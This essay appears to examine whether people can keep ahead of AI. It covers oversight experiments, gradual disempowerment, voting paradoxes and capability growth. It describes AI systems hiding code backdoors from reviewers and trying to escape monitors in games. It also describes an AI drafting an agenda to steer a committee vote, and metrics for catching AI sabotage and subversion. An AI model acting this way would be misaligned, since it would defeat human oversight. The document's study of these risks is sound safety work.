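
Scalable oversight refers to methods, such as debate and amplification, by which a weaker supervisor judges the work of a stronger system. Tegmark, who described the race between wisdom and power in 2016, later co-wrote *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which measures one part of that race. In the study, AI models played games in which an overseer tried to stop a more capable opponent.

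The researchers used Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. Each model got one rating as an overseer and another as the system under oversight, based on how often it won in each role. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The overseer has a 50% chance if the ratings are equal, 24% if it is 200 points behind, and 9% if it is 400 points behind.

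They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They proposed that skill at a game depends on general ability in three phases. Below some level g₁, a player is too weak for extra ability to help, like a toddler at chess. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line:

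skill = starting skill + α × (general ability − g₁)

The slope α is the points of skill a player gains for each point of general ability. Above g₂, more ability doesn't increase skill. In noughts and crosses, for example, two careful children would always draw, and so would two superintelligent players.

Engels and colleagues tested the curve on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent can then only reach 17 to 20. By the same reasoning, a player can win by landing on 1, 6, 11 and 16. Models that discovered this rule played equally well, regardless of how capable they were in general. In games of this kind, a supervisor that knows the rule can play as well as a superintelligence.

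The researchers then moved on to four games closer to real oversight. In Mafia, five villagers have to find out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters who argue for different answers. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer inspects programs in which another model may have hidden a flaw. In Wargames, a monitor at a fictional company tries to keep an AI system from escaping, and another model decides what happens. From the ratings, the researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

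| Game | How skill changed with general ability | Success at a gap of 400 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | The judge improved and the debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improved, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improved, the side hiding flaws faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The monitor improved and the AI system barely did | 9.4% |

Success rates fell further for larger gaps. Debate's success rate can't be compared directly with those of the other games, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while players who chose at random in the other games would almost never win. An estimate of 51.7% therefore means that debate gave the judge almost no help at this gap. The judges' improvement is more encouraging, because it suggests that better judges would win more often and that better debaters would not cancel this out. That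 pattern held on three of the four sets of questions, and on the fourth neither side improved much.

### Chains of overseers

These estimates already allow for intermediate overseers, an arrangement the researchers call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the most capable system. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for the steps.

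Suppose that skill in both roles rises by one point for each point of general ability. The final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, but the two have equal ratings in the game, so their "domain gap" is 0. This means that the game favours overseers. If an overseer and its opponent had the same general ability, the overseer would be 400 points ahead. In a chain of n equal steps, each overseer faces a system that is 400/n points more capable in general. The overseer's rating in the game is then 400 − 400/n points higher than its opponent's, and the probability that the whole chain succeeds is

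P(n) = (1 / (1 + 10^((400/n − 400)/400)))^n

With one step, the exponent of 10 is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and 0.76 × 0.76 is about 58%. With three, each step succeeds 82% of the time and the chain 56% of the time. The last column below gives the result if overseers have no such advantage, so that equally capable players are evenly matched:

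| Steps | Each step succeeds, game favours overseers | Chain succeeds, game favours overseers | Chain succeeds, no advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 3% |
| 5 | 86% | 48% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 89% | 31% | 0.03% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier but add more chances to fail. When the game favours overseers, two steps work best here. Chaining helps more when the gap is larger. With the same advantage for overseers and a general gap of 800 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and four steps succeed 33% of the time. When overseers have no advantage, every extra step lowers the chance of success.

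A success rate of 58% would be far too low for any other dangerous technology. Engels and colleagues point out that American rules require the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. The lead requirement is even more demanding because it always applies, so oversight has to succeed again with each new system. If oversight fails with probability p each time, and one failure is permanent, the chance that people are still in control falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p) systems. If a new system arrives every four months, this takes a little over two years at a 10% risk per system and 23 years at a 1% risk.

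### The limits of evidence from games

All the players in these games were AI models, so the results don't show how well people would oversee a stronger system. The researchers instructed the models to play the opponent, and a model that acts out an escape in a story might behave differently if it had a real chance to escape. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, so its scores are only a rough guide to ability. The calculation for chains assumes that the steps are independent, but one undetected problem could affect every later step. Newer and more capable models might also produce different curves.

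Some of these limits could make the results too pessimistic. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. Among the flaws that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the reviewer. However, the hidden flaws were simpler than real ones, and people would often have noticed them, so the game may make oversight look easier than it is. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. The method may be more useful, because a developer could measure such curves in realistic tests and use them to estimate its safety range, Joe Carlsmith's term for the most capable systems a developer can safely build or deploy.

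A later test shows that a very weak supervisor can sometimes be enough. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) placed a trained agent in a simple grid world and added lava that it had not met in training. At each step, the agent could act on its own or ask for oversight, and a simulated human could trust it or intervene. This overseer knew nothing about the agent's goal and, when it intervened, chose at random among the moves that didn't lead into lava. The two learned to cooperate, with the agent asking for oversight near the lava and acting alone elsewhere. The agent reached its goal without entering the lava.

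Overman and Bayati repeated the experiment with two language models in more realistic tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, where a mistake could let in the wrong person. Safety violations fell there too. They also proved that, under certain conditions on both sides' incentives, an agent that benefits from acting more independently can't make the human worse off by doing so.

In these experiments, the agent had, or learned, much the same goal as its supervisor. Overman and Bayati designed the model for agents that cause harm by accident, and deliberately gave the human no way to overrule an agent that chose not to ask.

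## Whether better judgement keeps people in control

Someone who sees an AI agent's mistake but cannot overrule the agent does not control it. In the same way, humanity could judge better than AI systems and still not be in charge of them. To stay in charge, a group must see what is right, agree on it, decide in time, have the authority to enforce its decision, and be able to count on people and machines to obey. The lead requirement makes this easy to forget, because it seems natural to assume that better judgement brings control.

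### From judgement to control

Groups have failed at each of these steps even when they had the knowledge they needed. In January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger took off, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that the rockets' rubber seals might fail in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the warning. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight.

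In March 2019 members of the British House of Commons knew that the country would leave the European Union without a deal if nobody acted, but they could not agree on what to do instead. They rejected leaving without a deal by 400 votes to 160, and on the same evening they voted down all seven alternatives put to them.

Agreement can also come too late. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not finish banning asbestos until 1999. A government may have only weeks to decide about a new AI model.

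The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, decided quickly but lacked the power to enforce its decision. Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and within days the League declared Italy the aggressor. Its members imposed sanctions but left out oil, and the League had no army of its own. Italy took the Ethiopian capital the following May.

People may ignore even a body with clear legal authority. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that separate public schools for black and white children were unconstitutional. Ten years later, only about one black child in a hundred in the South went to school with white children.

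Better judgement alone may achieve little. Suppose a society succeeds at each of the five steps 90% of the time, provided it has managed the steps before. It then completes all five, from insight to obedience, 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If it always saw what was right but was no better at the other four steps, that figure would rise only to 66%. Raising the success rate at every step to 95% would bring it to 77%.

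### Three sensible people with no collective preference

Agreement can fail even when everyone is well informed and reasonable. Suppose a committee of three has to decide whether to release a new AI model to everyone, release it only to approved partners, or withhold it. All three accept the same facts about the model, but they care about different things:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
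| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economist | Everyone | Partners | Withhold |
| Security expert | Partners | Withhold | Everyone |
| Civil liberties lawyer | Withhold | Everyone | Partners |

The economist wants as many people as possible to benefit from the model. The security expert wants defenders to have it and attackers not to. The lawyer would rather nobody had it, but thinks the worst outcome is a powerful tool in the hands of a few favoured companies.

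If they vote on two options at a time, "everyone" beats "partners" by two to one, because the economist and the lawyer prefer it. "Partners" beats "withhold" by two to one, and "withhold" beats "everyone" by two to one. Whatever the committee chooses, a majority would prefer another option, so the person who sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. If the committee first chooses between "everyone" and "partners", "everyone" wins and then loses to "withhold". If it starts with "partners" and "withhold", "partners" wins and then loses to "everyone". An AI system that drafted the agenda could exploit this without saying anything false.

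Other voting methods can't remove the problem entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking can meet four modest conditions at once. The conditions are that the rule must work for any set of individual rankings, follow any preference that everyone shares, compare two options only by how people rank those two, and not always copy one person's ranking.

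Cycles need not be common. If three voters ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. An odd number of voters can't produce one if the options form a line, such as low, medium and high spending, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The lawyer breaks this pattern by ranking the compromise last.

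The committee can still foresee the results of each option better than an AI system. However, it has no single will to keep ahead of AI until it adopts a voting procedure, and that procedure partly determines what the "collective will" is. This applies even more to humanity, whose members disagree about far more than three options and share no procedure for settling most of these disagreements.

### Control that depends on being needed

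*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any failure of intelligence. It starts by claiming that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but are not guaranteed to. People steer these systems openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them less obviously, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.

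In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of economic output for over a century. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output, and consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. States also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. On October 9th 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig, and the armed forces sent to the city let them pass.

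Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds of influence weaken if AI systems take over most of this work. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers with AI, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to consider what its citizens want. Markets already reward some harmful things, such as addictive entertainment, and AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively. Losing influence in one area also makes losses in other areas harder to reverse, because companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion. People might stay comfortable while losing their influence, but in the worst case they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

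All of this can happen without an AI system that seeks power. A firm that insists on strict human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps human officers may fall behind its rivals. Their leaders may understand exactly where this leads. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore describes a failure of authority and obedience, which better judgement would not necessarily prevent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that the drift could start with individual users, if people working with AI outcompeted people working alone while producing work that reflected human values less well.

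The main evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and depend less on everyone else. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, applies this comparison to a state funded by AI. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for at least the last two. Saudi citizens are fairly well off on average but cannot vote out their king, so the comparison is better evidence that people would lose power than that they would become poor. Norway also earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, but it was already one before it found the oil, and most Norwegians work and pay taxes. The proposed tax would itself make the state depend on AI for income.

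### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted on an internet forum, accepts that most people could lose power in this way but doubts that everyone would. If human labour becomes worthless, income goes to the people who own the machines. AI systems can invest for them, and governments can tax what the AI systems earn. People with money also decide which films and news services succeed. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them of any danger to their position.

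According to the critique, everyone would lose power only if AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued something other than what people want. As a rough guess, it puts the chance of all humans losing power without misalignment at a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so people would depend more on the state. A supporter of the paper added that someone who loses their savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Kulveit also doubted that formal ownership guarantees real control. Britain still collects taxes in the name of His Majesty, who has no say in how the government spends them. He expects the AI systems inside a government to serve the institution, and the officials nominally in charge to end up approving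 whatever the systems propose.

The example of kings is disputed. In an interview that Wilbin quotes, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, compares people with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. A commenter on the forum objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded, and later British kings gave way knowing this. That looks more like a violent takeover by AI followed by surrenders elsewhere than a quiet loss of power. The history shows that people can keep a title after losing the power behind it, but it is weak evidence that they can lose power without a fight.

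Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the whole scenario for leaving out such fights. He argues that it shows society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition and includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The mere expectation of powerful AI could therefore set off conflicts that stop or redirect its spread.

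This is a fair criticism of the paper as a forecast, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken it. Their argument also implies that people can resist far more effectively while they still have labour to withdraw and votes that count. This weakens another suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that a slow problem leaves time to respond once it is clear, because by then the people who most want to respond may have little bargaining power left.

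### Whether smarter rivals cooperate better

Much of this dispute depends on whether people who see a shared danger can agree to avoid it. Duvenaud says he is unsure whether such problems get easier or harder "as everyone gets smarter together". If countries in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might end the race, but they might also compete to make the first irreversible threat, or reject a complicated compromise for fear of losing power later. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that everyone may see a world war coming and still make it more likely by trying to prevent it.

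A simple game shows how the trap that Tegmark blames for overfishing can catch even intelligent players. Two states each score 3 if both hold back from an arms race and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single round, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so two perfectly informed states will both race and score 1. If the game repeats, each can threaten to race forever after a betrayal. Holding back then pays as long as

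3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

where d is the probability of another round. This is true whenever d is at least one half.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects leaders to be in a repeated game of this kind and to cooperate. But if one state could disarm the other by winning a single race, there might be no later round in which to punish it. The threat of punishment also fails if states can't detect cheating. The critique acknowledges this difficulty in its best case for the opposing side, where one country's AI might need to inspect all of another's training data and code to trust its promises, and the other country would refuse in order to protect its secrets. Better judgement would help here mainly if it led to better ways of verifying promises.

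### Institutions and AI as things to control

People already try to control powerful entities that no individual fully understands, including central banks and armies. In *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, Douglas (2025) proposes making civilisation coherent enough not to destroy itself, but suggests that this might run into a "civilizational alignment problem". He notes that people are "less than perfect" at overseeing institutions and making them accept correction.

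A commenter took this to mean that institutions are harder to control than AI, and objected that the comparison was unfair. The commenter argued that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, should be compared with a future AI able to do its job rather than with a present-day chatbot, and thought the bank would be much easier to control than that AI. Politicians can tell the bank to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and it basically does so within legal and ethical limits. If an AI with the same powers behaved as well, the commenter said, people would say that someone had solved the alignment problem.

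The commenter still thought institutions might be harder to control than AI systems in some ways. Researchers can copy an AI system and test the copies, but they can't copy a central bank. They also can't look inside its employees' brains or adjust its behaviour in small steps, as they do when training a model. And because powerful institutions already exist, reformers face resistance when they try to change them. The disagreement turned out to come from a misreading. Douglas explained that he had meant only that control of institutions is imperfect, and the commenter admitted having read "less than perfect" as "less perfect".

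Another of Douglas's points holds despite the misunderstanding. Replacing the Federal Reserve with a perfectly obedient AI would raise the question of whom the AI should obey. If it obeys an institution, someone has to control that institution. If it obeys the public, someone has to combine the preferences of millions of people, which runs into the problems Arrow described.

The comparison partly supports the oversight reading, since people control organisations that know more than any one person does. But the bank's good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI doing the same job would behave well. The bank's staff can resign, leak documents or refuse to break the law, and they have to live in the economy they manage. An AI replacement could have the same written goals and none of these restraints. Even with these restraints, the bank makes mistakes. US inflation passed 9% in 2022, far above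 the bank's 2% target.

### Intelligence and wisdom

Some people object that the lead requirement should be about wisdom rather than intelligence. Intelligence helps a group reach its goals, but wisdom also includes choosing goals worth reaching and knowing when to doubt oneself. More intelligence would have made the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme more dangerous. The country employed thousands of capable scientists on it after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

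Greater intelligence can still help people act wisely, because a group that forecasts well can see the harm in a plan before carrying it out, but the group may ignore its own forecast. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a defender of the paper asked why truthful AI advisers would save political leaders who regularly appoint and follow bad human advisers. Duvenaud's example of clickbait involves no lack of knowledge. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and producers know it is poor, but producers who make something better lose their audience.

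Some disagreements about AI also come from different values, and greater intelligence will not necessarily resolve them. Douglas points out that some people would accept a substantial risk from AI for the chance of medical advances in time to save their families. People who reject that gamble are not necessarily wiser.

The distinction between intelligence and wisdom can also be used to argue against keeping people in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, much like leaving them to a ten-year-old. If such an AI existed and people could be sure it was well aligned, the lead requirement would make the world worse. But the oversight reading requires people to be sure, and a handover to the wrong system might be impossible to undo. Adding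 wisdom to the requirement would make it more sensible but much harder to test, because, as with Tegmark's race, there is no unit for measuring wisdom.

### Better decisions for a ruling group

A government that outperformed every AI system would satisfy the ability reading even if it also outwitted its own citizens. Officials who foresee threats, agree quickly and act together are well placed to restrain AI, but also to keep themselves in power. Douglas acknowledges that a dictatorship would be the easy way to make a civilisation coherent enough not to destroy itself. He thinks governments may need to become much stronger in some respects, and democratic oversight much stronger at the same time.

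AI could tilt this balance towards the rulers. Kulveit and colleagues note that government-controlled AI officials would not build power bases or disobey out of conscience. AI surveillance might also allow a state to stop protests before they start. Duvenaud worries that governments will keep AI systems that do whatever they ask and allow the public only restricted versions. Most people want AI to refuse to help build a bomb, but a government could also make it refuse to help organise an effective protest. Tools that help large groups agree could also help insiders collude.

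An emergency would make such a shift easier. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, argues that catastrophes have historically made it easier for governments to seize power, and that an AI disaster could allow policies that voters would reject today. It concludes that anyone who values liberty should support technology that prevents such disasters. Greater coordination could also divide a society. A commenter on Douglas's essay asked what would prevent a few well-organised factions from forming, each at peace internally but mistaken about something crucial and at war with the others.

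*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests two protections for ordinary people. Everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. The state could also tax AI, give everyone a share of the money to invest, and require them by law to live on the returns, so their income would not depend on a new political decision every year. But both protections depend on the state, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal the law.

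## Keeping AI capability within what people can supervise

Under the margin reading, developers should not build any AI system that people can't yet supervise. AI could still be better than people at many tasks, and people would not need a method for overseeing a superintelligence, because nobody would have built one. But someone would have to work out which systems people can supervise, and every developer would have to stay within that limit.

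### The capability frontier and the safety range

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this task with a simple model in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* In this model, each developer has to keep its capability frontier within its safety range, which extends up to the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. Power here includes what a developer lets a system do, so an agent with the password to a company's bank account counts as more powerful than the same agent without it.

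Three "security factors" help keep AI capability within the range that people can supervise. Safety progress extends that range, for example through better control of a system's motives, tighter limits on its options or stronger defences in the outside world. Developers use risk evaluation to judge how close frontier capability is to the edge of the range. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back or steer development when going further would be unsafe.

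Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas at the slightest touch. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak torch for finding it, and they can stand still while the lamp works. They can't use the lamp on slime they haven't seen, and seeing it doesn't protect them if they can't stop. The American review of new models is a form of risk evaluation, like the torch, and the power to block a release is a form of restraint, like standing still. Neither makes it safer to build a more capable model, which is the lamp's role.

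The model is harder to apply when there are several developers. A cautious company can stay within its range while a rival with weaker safeguards exceeds its own, and each may take greater risks for fear that the other will gain power or market share. Developers can also help each other by sharing safety research, which extends their rivals' ranges as well as their own.

Carlsmith acknowledges that capability has many dimensions and that safety is a matter of degree. A model could be within the safety range for drafting contracts but outside it for finding software flaws. A developer that accepts a 1% risk of losing control has a wider range than one that accepts 0.01%. Saying that a model is "within the safety range" therefore means little without naming the ability and the acceptable risk.

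John, a commenter on a later essay by Carlsmith, finds another ambiguity in the safety range. It could mean the most capable system a company could deploy safely if it did everything right, or the most capable one it could deploy safely given how well its staff really coordinate. John thinks the difference may be very large, because no company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated versions and preferred the simple one. The margin reading requires the realistic meaning, because it concerns what people can supervise now, with the staff, tools and habits they have.

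### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) offer a way to track how well actual supervision keeps up in AI research and development (R&D), where AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors. They define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight this work needs and the oversight it gets. They distinguish both from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff and tools available. A company can have the capacity and not use it, because reviewing takes time and money.

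Suppose 100 changes to a company's code need human review each week. The staff can check 120 and do check all 100, so there is no gap. Then AI agents raise the number that need review to 400. New monitoring tools double the staff's capacity to 240, but with a deadline approaching they check only 200. The gap is now 200 changes a week, even though oversight capacity has doubled. If the agents became so reliable that only half of those 400 changes needed review, the gap would close.

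Automating AI research can narrow the gap between AI capability and what people can supervise. Agents can take over routine coding, which frees researchers to review. They leave logs and written reasoning for auditors to read, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. But agents produce more work for people to check, and some of it may rest on mathematics that the reviewers don't know. Researchers who no longer write code also risk losing their skills. If companies come to employ far fewer researchers, a handful of people may decide whether to build dangerous systems, with few colleagues in a position to object. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential, because each new model may be a bigger advance than the one before.

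Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Five of them bear most directly on oversight:

| Metric | What it would measure | A weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted sabotage | How often a company catches an AI system that it has told to subvert its research | A system following such orders may behave differently from one acting on its own |
| Defects in AI-generated work | How many errors remain after different levels of human review | Some defects come to light only years later |
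| Real subversion incidents | How often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour | The systems may evade detection |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How far people rely on AI when, for example, they launch a training run | Researchers may understate it to protect their reputations |
| Researchers' time | How much of it goes into reviewing AI output | An hour of review can be careful or careless |

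The other nine include benchmark scores, staff surveys, the number of researchers and lists of what AI systems may do without approval. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, it would be a serious warning if people relied more on AI for major decisions while defects in its work became more common.

The researchers expect companies to publish benchmark results and staff surveys fairly willingly. Data on defects and subversion are more sensitive, and data on AI's part in major decisions are the most sensitive, so the researchers suggest confidential reports to governments. Without such reports, outsiders will learn much more about the capability frontier than about the safety range. The metrics track changes in the need for oversight rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much to give up for safety. A company could use them to see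 that its gap is growing, but not to determine exactly where to stop.

### A condition on growth rates

The margin can be turned into simple arithmetic if one unit serves for both sides. Suppose AI systems can do tasks that take a person C hours, and people can reliably supervise AI on tasks of up to S hours. The lead is L = S/C. If supervision grows by a factor of s each year and capability by a factor of c, the lead after t years is L × (s/c)^t. When c is greater than s, the lead is gone after

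t = ln(L) / ln(c/s)

years. When c is no greater than s, people never lose it.

This example applies the formula to invented figures, except for the growth rate of AI capability, which is close to recent measurements. At the start, people can supervise 100-hour tasks and AI systems can do 10-hour tasks, so people are ten times ahead. The length of task people can supervise doubles every year, while the length AI can do grows eightfold. After one year, people can supervise 200 hours and AI can do 80. After two years, people can supervise 400 and AI can do 640. The lead disappears after about 1.7 years. Starting a hundred times ahead instead of ten would add only about another 1.7 years, for a total of about 3.3.

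The table shows how long the lead lasts at other rates of growth:

| Growth of capability per year | Tenfold lead, supervision doubles yearly | Hundredfold lead, supervision doubles yearly | Tenfold lead, supervision quadruples yearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3-fold | 4.7 years | 9.3 years | Permanent |
| Eightfold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Tenfold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 2.5 years |

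A lead "at every moment" therefore depends in the long run on growth rates, and the size of the initial lead only determines how much time people have to change them. Under the oversight reading, they have to make supervision grow faster. The margin reading also allows them to slow the growth of capability, and once the lead is gone, developers would have to hold capability to the pace of supervision. They would give up more capability each year to do this. In the example, unrestrained AI systems would be at 6.4 times the level people can supervise after three years and almost 26 times that level after four, so a developer would gain more each year by ignoring the limit.

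Developers would also have to stop early, because they can't measure the lead exactly or instantly. If they might underestimate capability by a factor of two, they must stop while the measured lead is still twofold, which is half a year sooner. If each evaluation takes three months, they must stop another three months before that. This leaves about 11 months of the 1.7 years that they can safely use.

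The weak point of this arithmetic is its unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, on which each extra unit is the same improvement, as each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of heating. Existing measures track something related to capability, but may stretch or compress it. In the first year of the example, people went from 100 hours to 200 and AI went from 10 to 80. The same data support the opposite forecast if both keep adding the same number of hours each year instead of multiplying. People would then gain 100 hours a year and AI 70, so AI would never catch up. Lewis's objection matters less for comparing people and AI today, because stretching or compressing a shared scale doesn't change who is ahead.

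### Whether a threshold is enough

Growth rates would matter less if a society could become competent enough once and for all. Douglas argues in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* that humanity could largely eliminate the risk of destroying itself, possibly forever, once its collective reasoning, coordination and control over institutions passed some threshold, perhaps a high one. He reasons that hardly anybody wants the world to end, so people would end it only if they failed to understand the danger or to act together. A society past the threshold could put off the problem of controlling advanced AI for as long as it needed to.

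A commenter objected that improving a society's judgement is "an infinite endeavor", because new technologies create problems that the old methods weren't meant to solve. The commenter thought people might reach a position where they could expect things to go well for a very long time, but only if they kept developing their methods. Douglas agreed, and now describes the goal as a tipping point beyond which a society can keep solving problems as they arise, followed by continual work.

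The revised claim is consistent with the arithmetic. A society with a fixed level of competence would eventually lose its lead over AI systems that kept improving, but one that could reliably decide how fast those systems improve could keep its lead by holding c down to s. The threshold is then the point at which people control the growth rate of capability, and they would have to keep that control in every later year.

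Douglas suspects that models available when he wrote, such as Claude 4, could already do much of the work for which everyone needs access to a model. Diplomacy and oversight of AI companies may require more advanced models, but only a few people would have to use them. He concedes that the plan fails if AI progress is very fast.

### How fast capability is growing

The example's eightfold yearly growth is based on measurements of METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes skilled people) that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, which amounts to eightfold growth a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the figures from January 2026, METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, but recent growth is about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*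 predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) will take up a sizeable share of computing spending and can no longer expand so quickly.

No slowdown was obvious by November. Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in their update that month. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

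*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The best models' time horizons are now far above that range, so the finding casts more doubt on the older part of the trend than on the recent part.

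Naam objects more broadly that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, while real work is messy. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the length of research task OpenAI's agents could handle grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. At these lower success rates, the length of task they could handle appears to have at least doubled in seven months, which is equivalent to about 3.3-fold growth a year.

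An employer who wants dependable work will care more about the 80% figure. For safety, lower success rates can matter just as much, because a system that can break into a network once in four attempts may be able to try again. Even 3.3-fold annual growth would outpace supervision that doubles each year.

### Acceleration inside the companies

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, shows less dramatic progress at the public frontier. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the index, estimated that it had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But Carlsmith's definition of the capability frontier includes models that companies have built but not released, which outsiders rarely see.

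METR saw some of them at Anthropic between August 12th and October 29th 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

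Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but the company used its own models to make these ratings. METR found that people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast.

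The estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

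Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his argument that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, openness can improve risk evaluation but also speed up AI development. A trusted outside evaluator is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves the public relying on the evaluator's judgement.

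The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration in AI R&D, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) A developer that relied on these forecasts to decide when to stop would have stopped too late.

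### How fast supervision is growing

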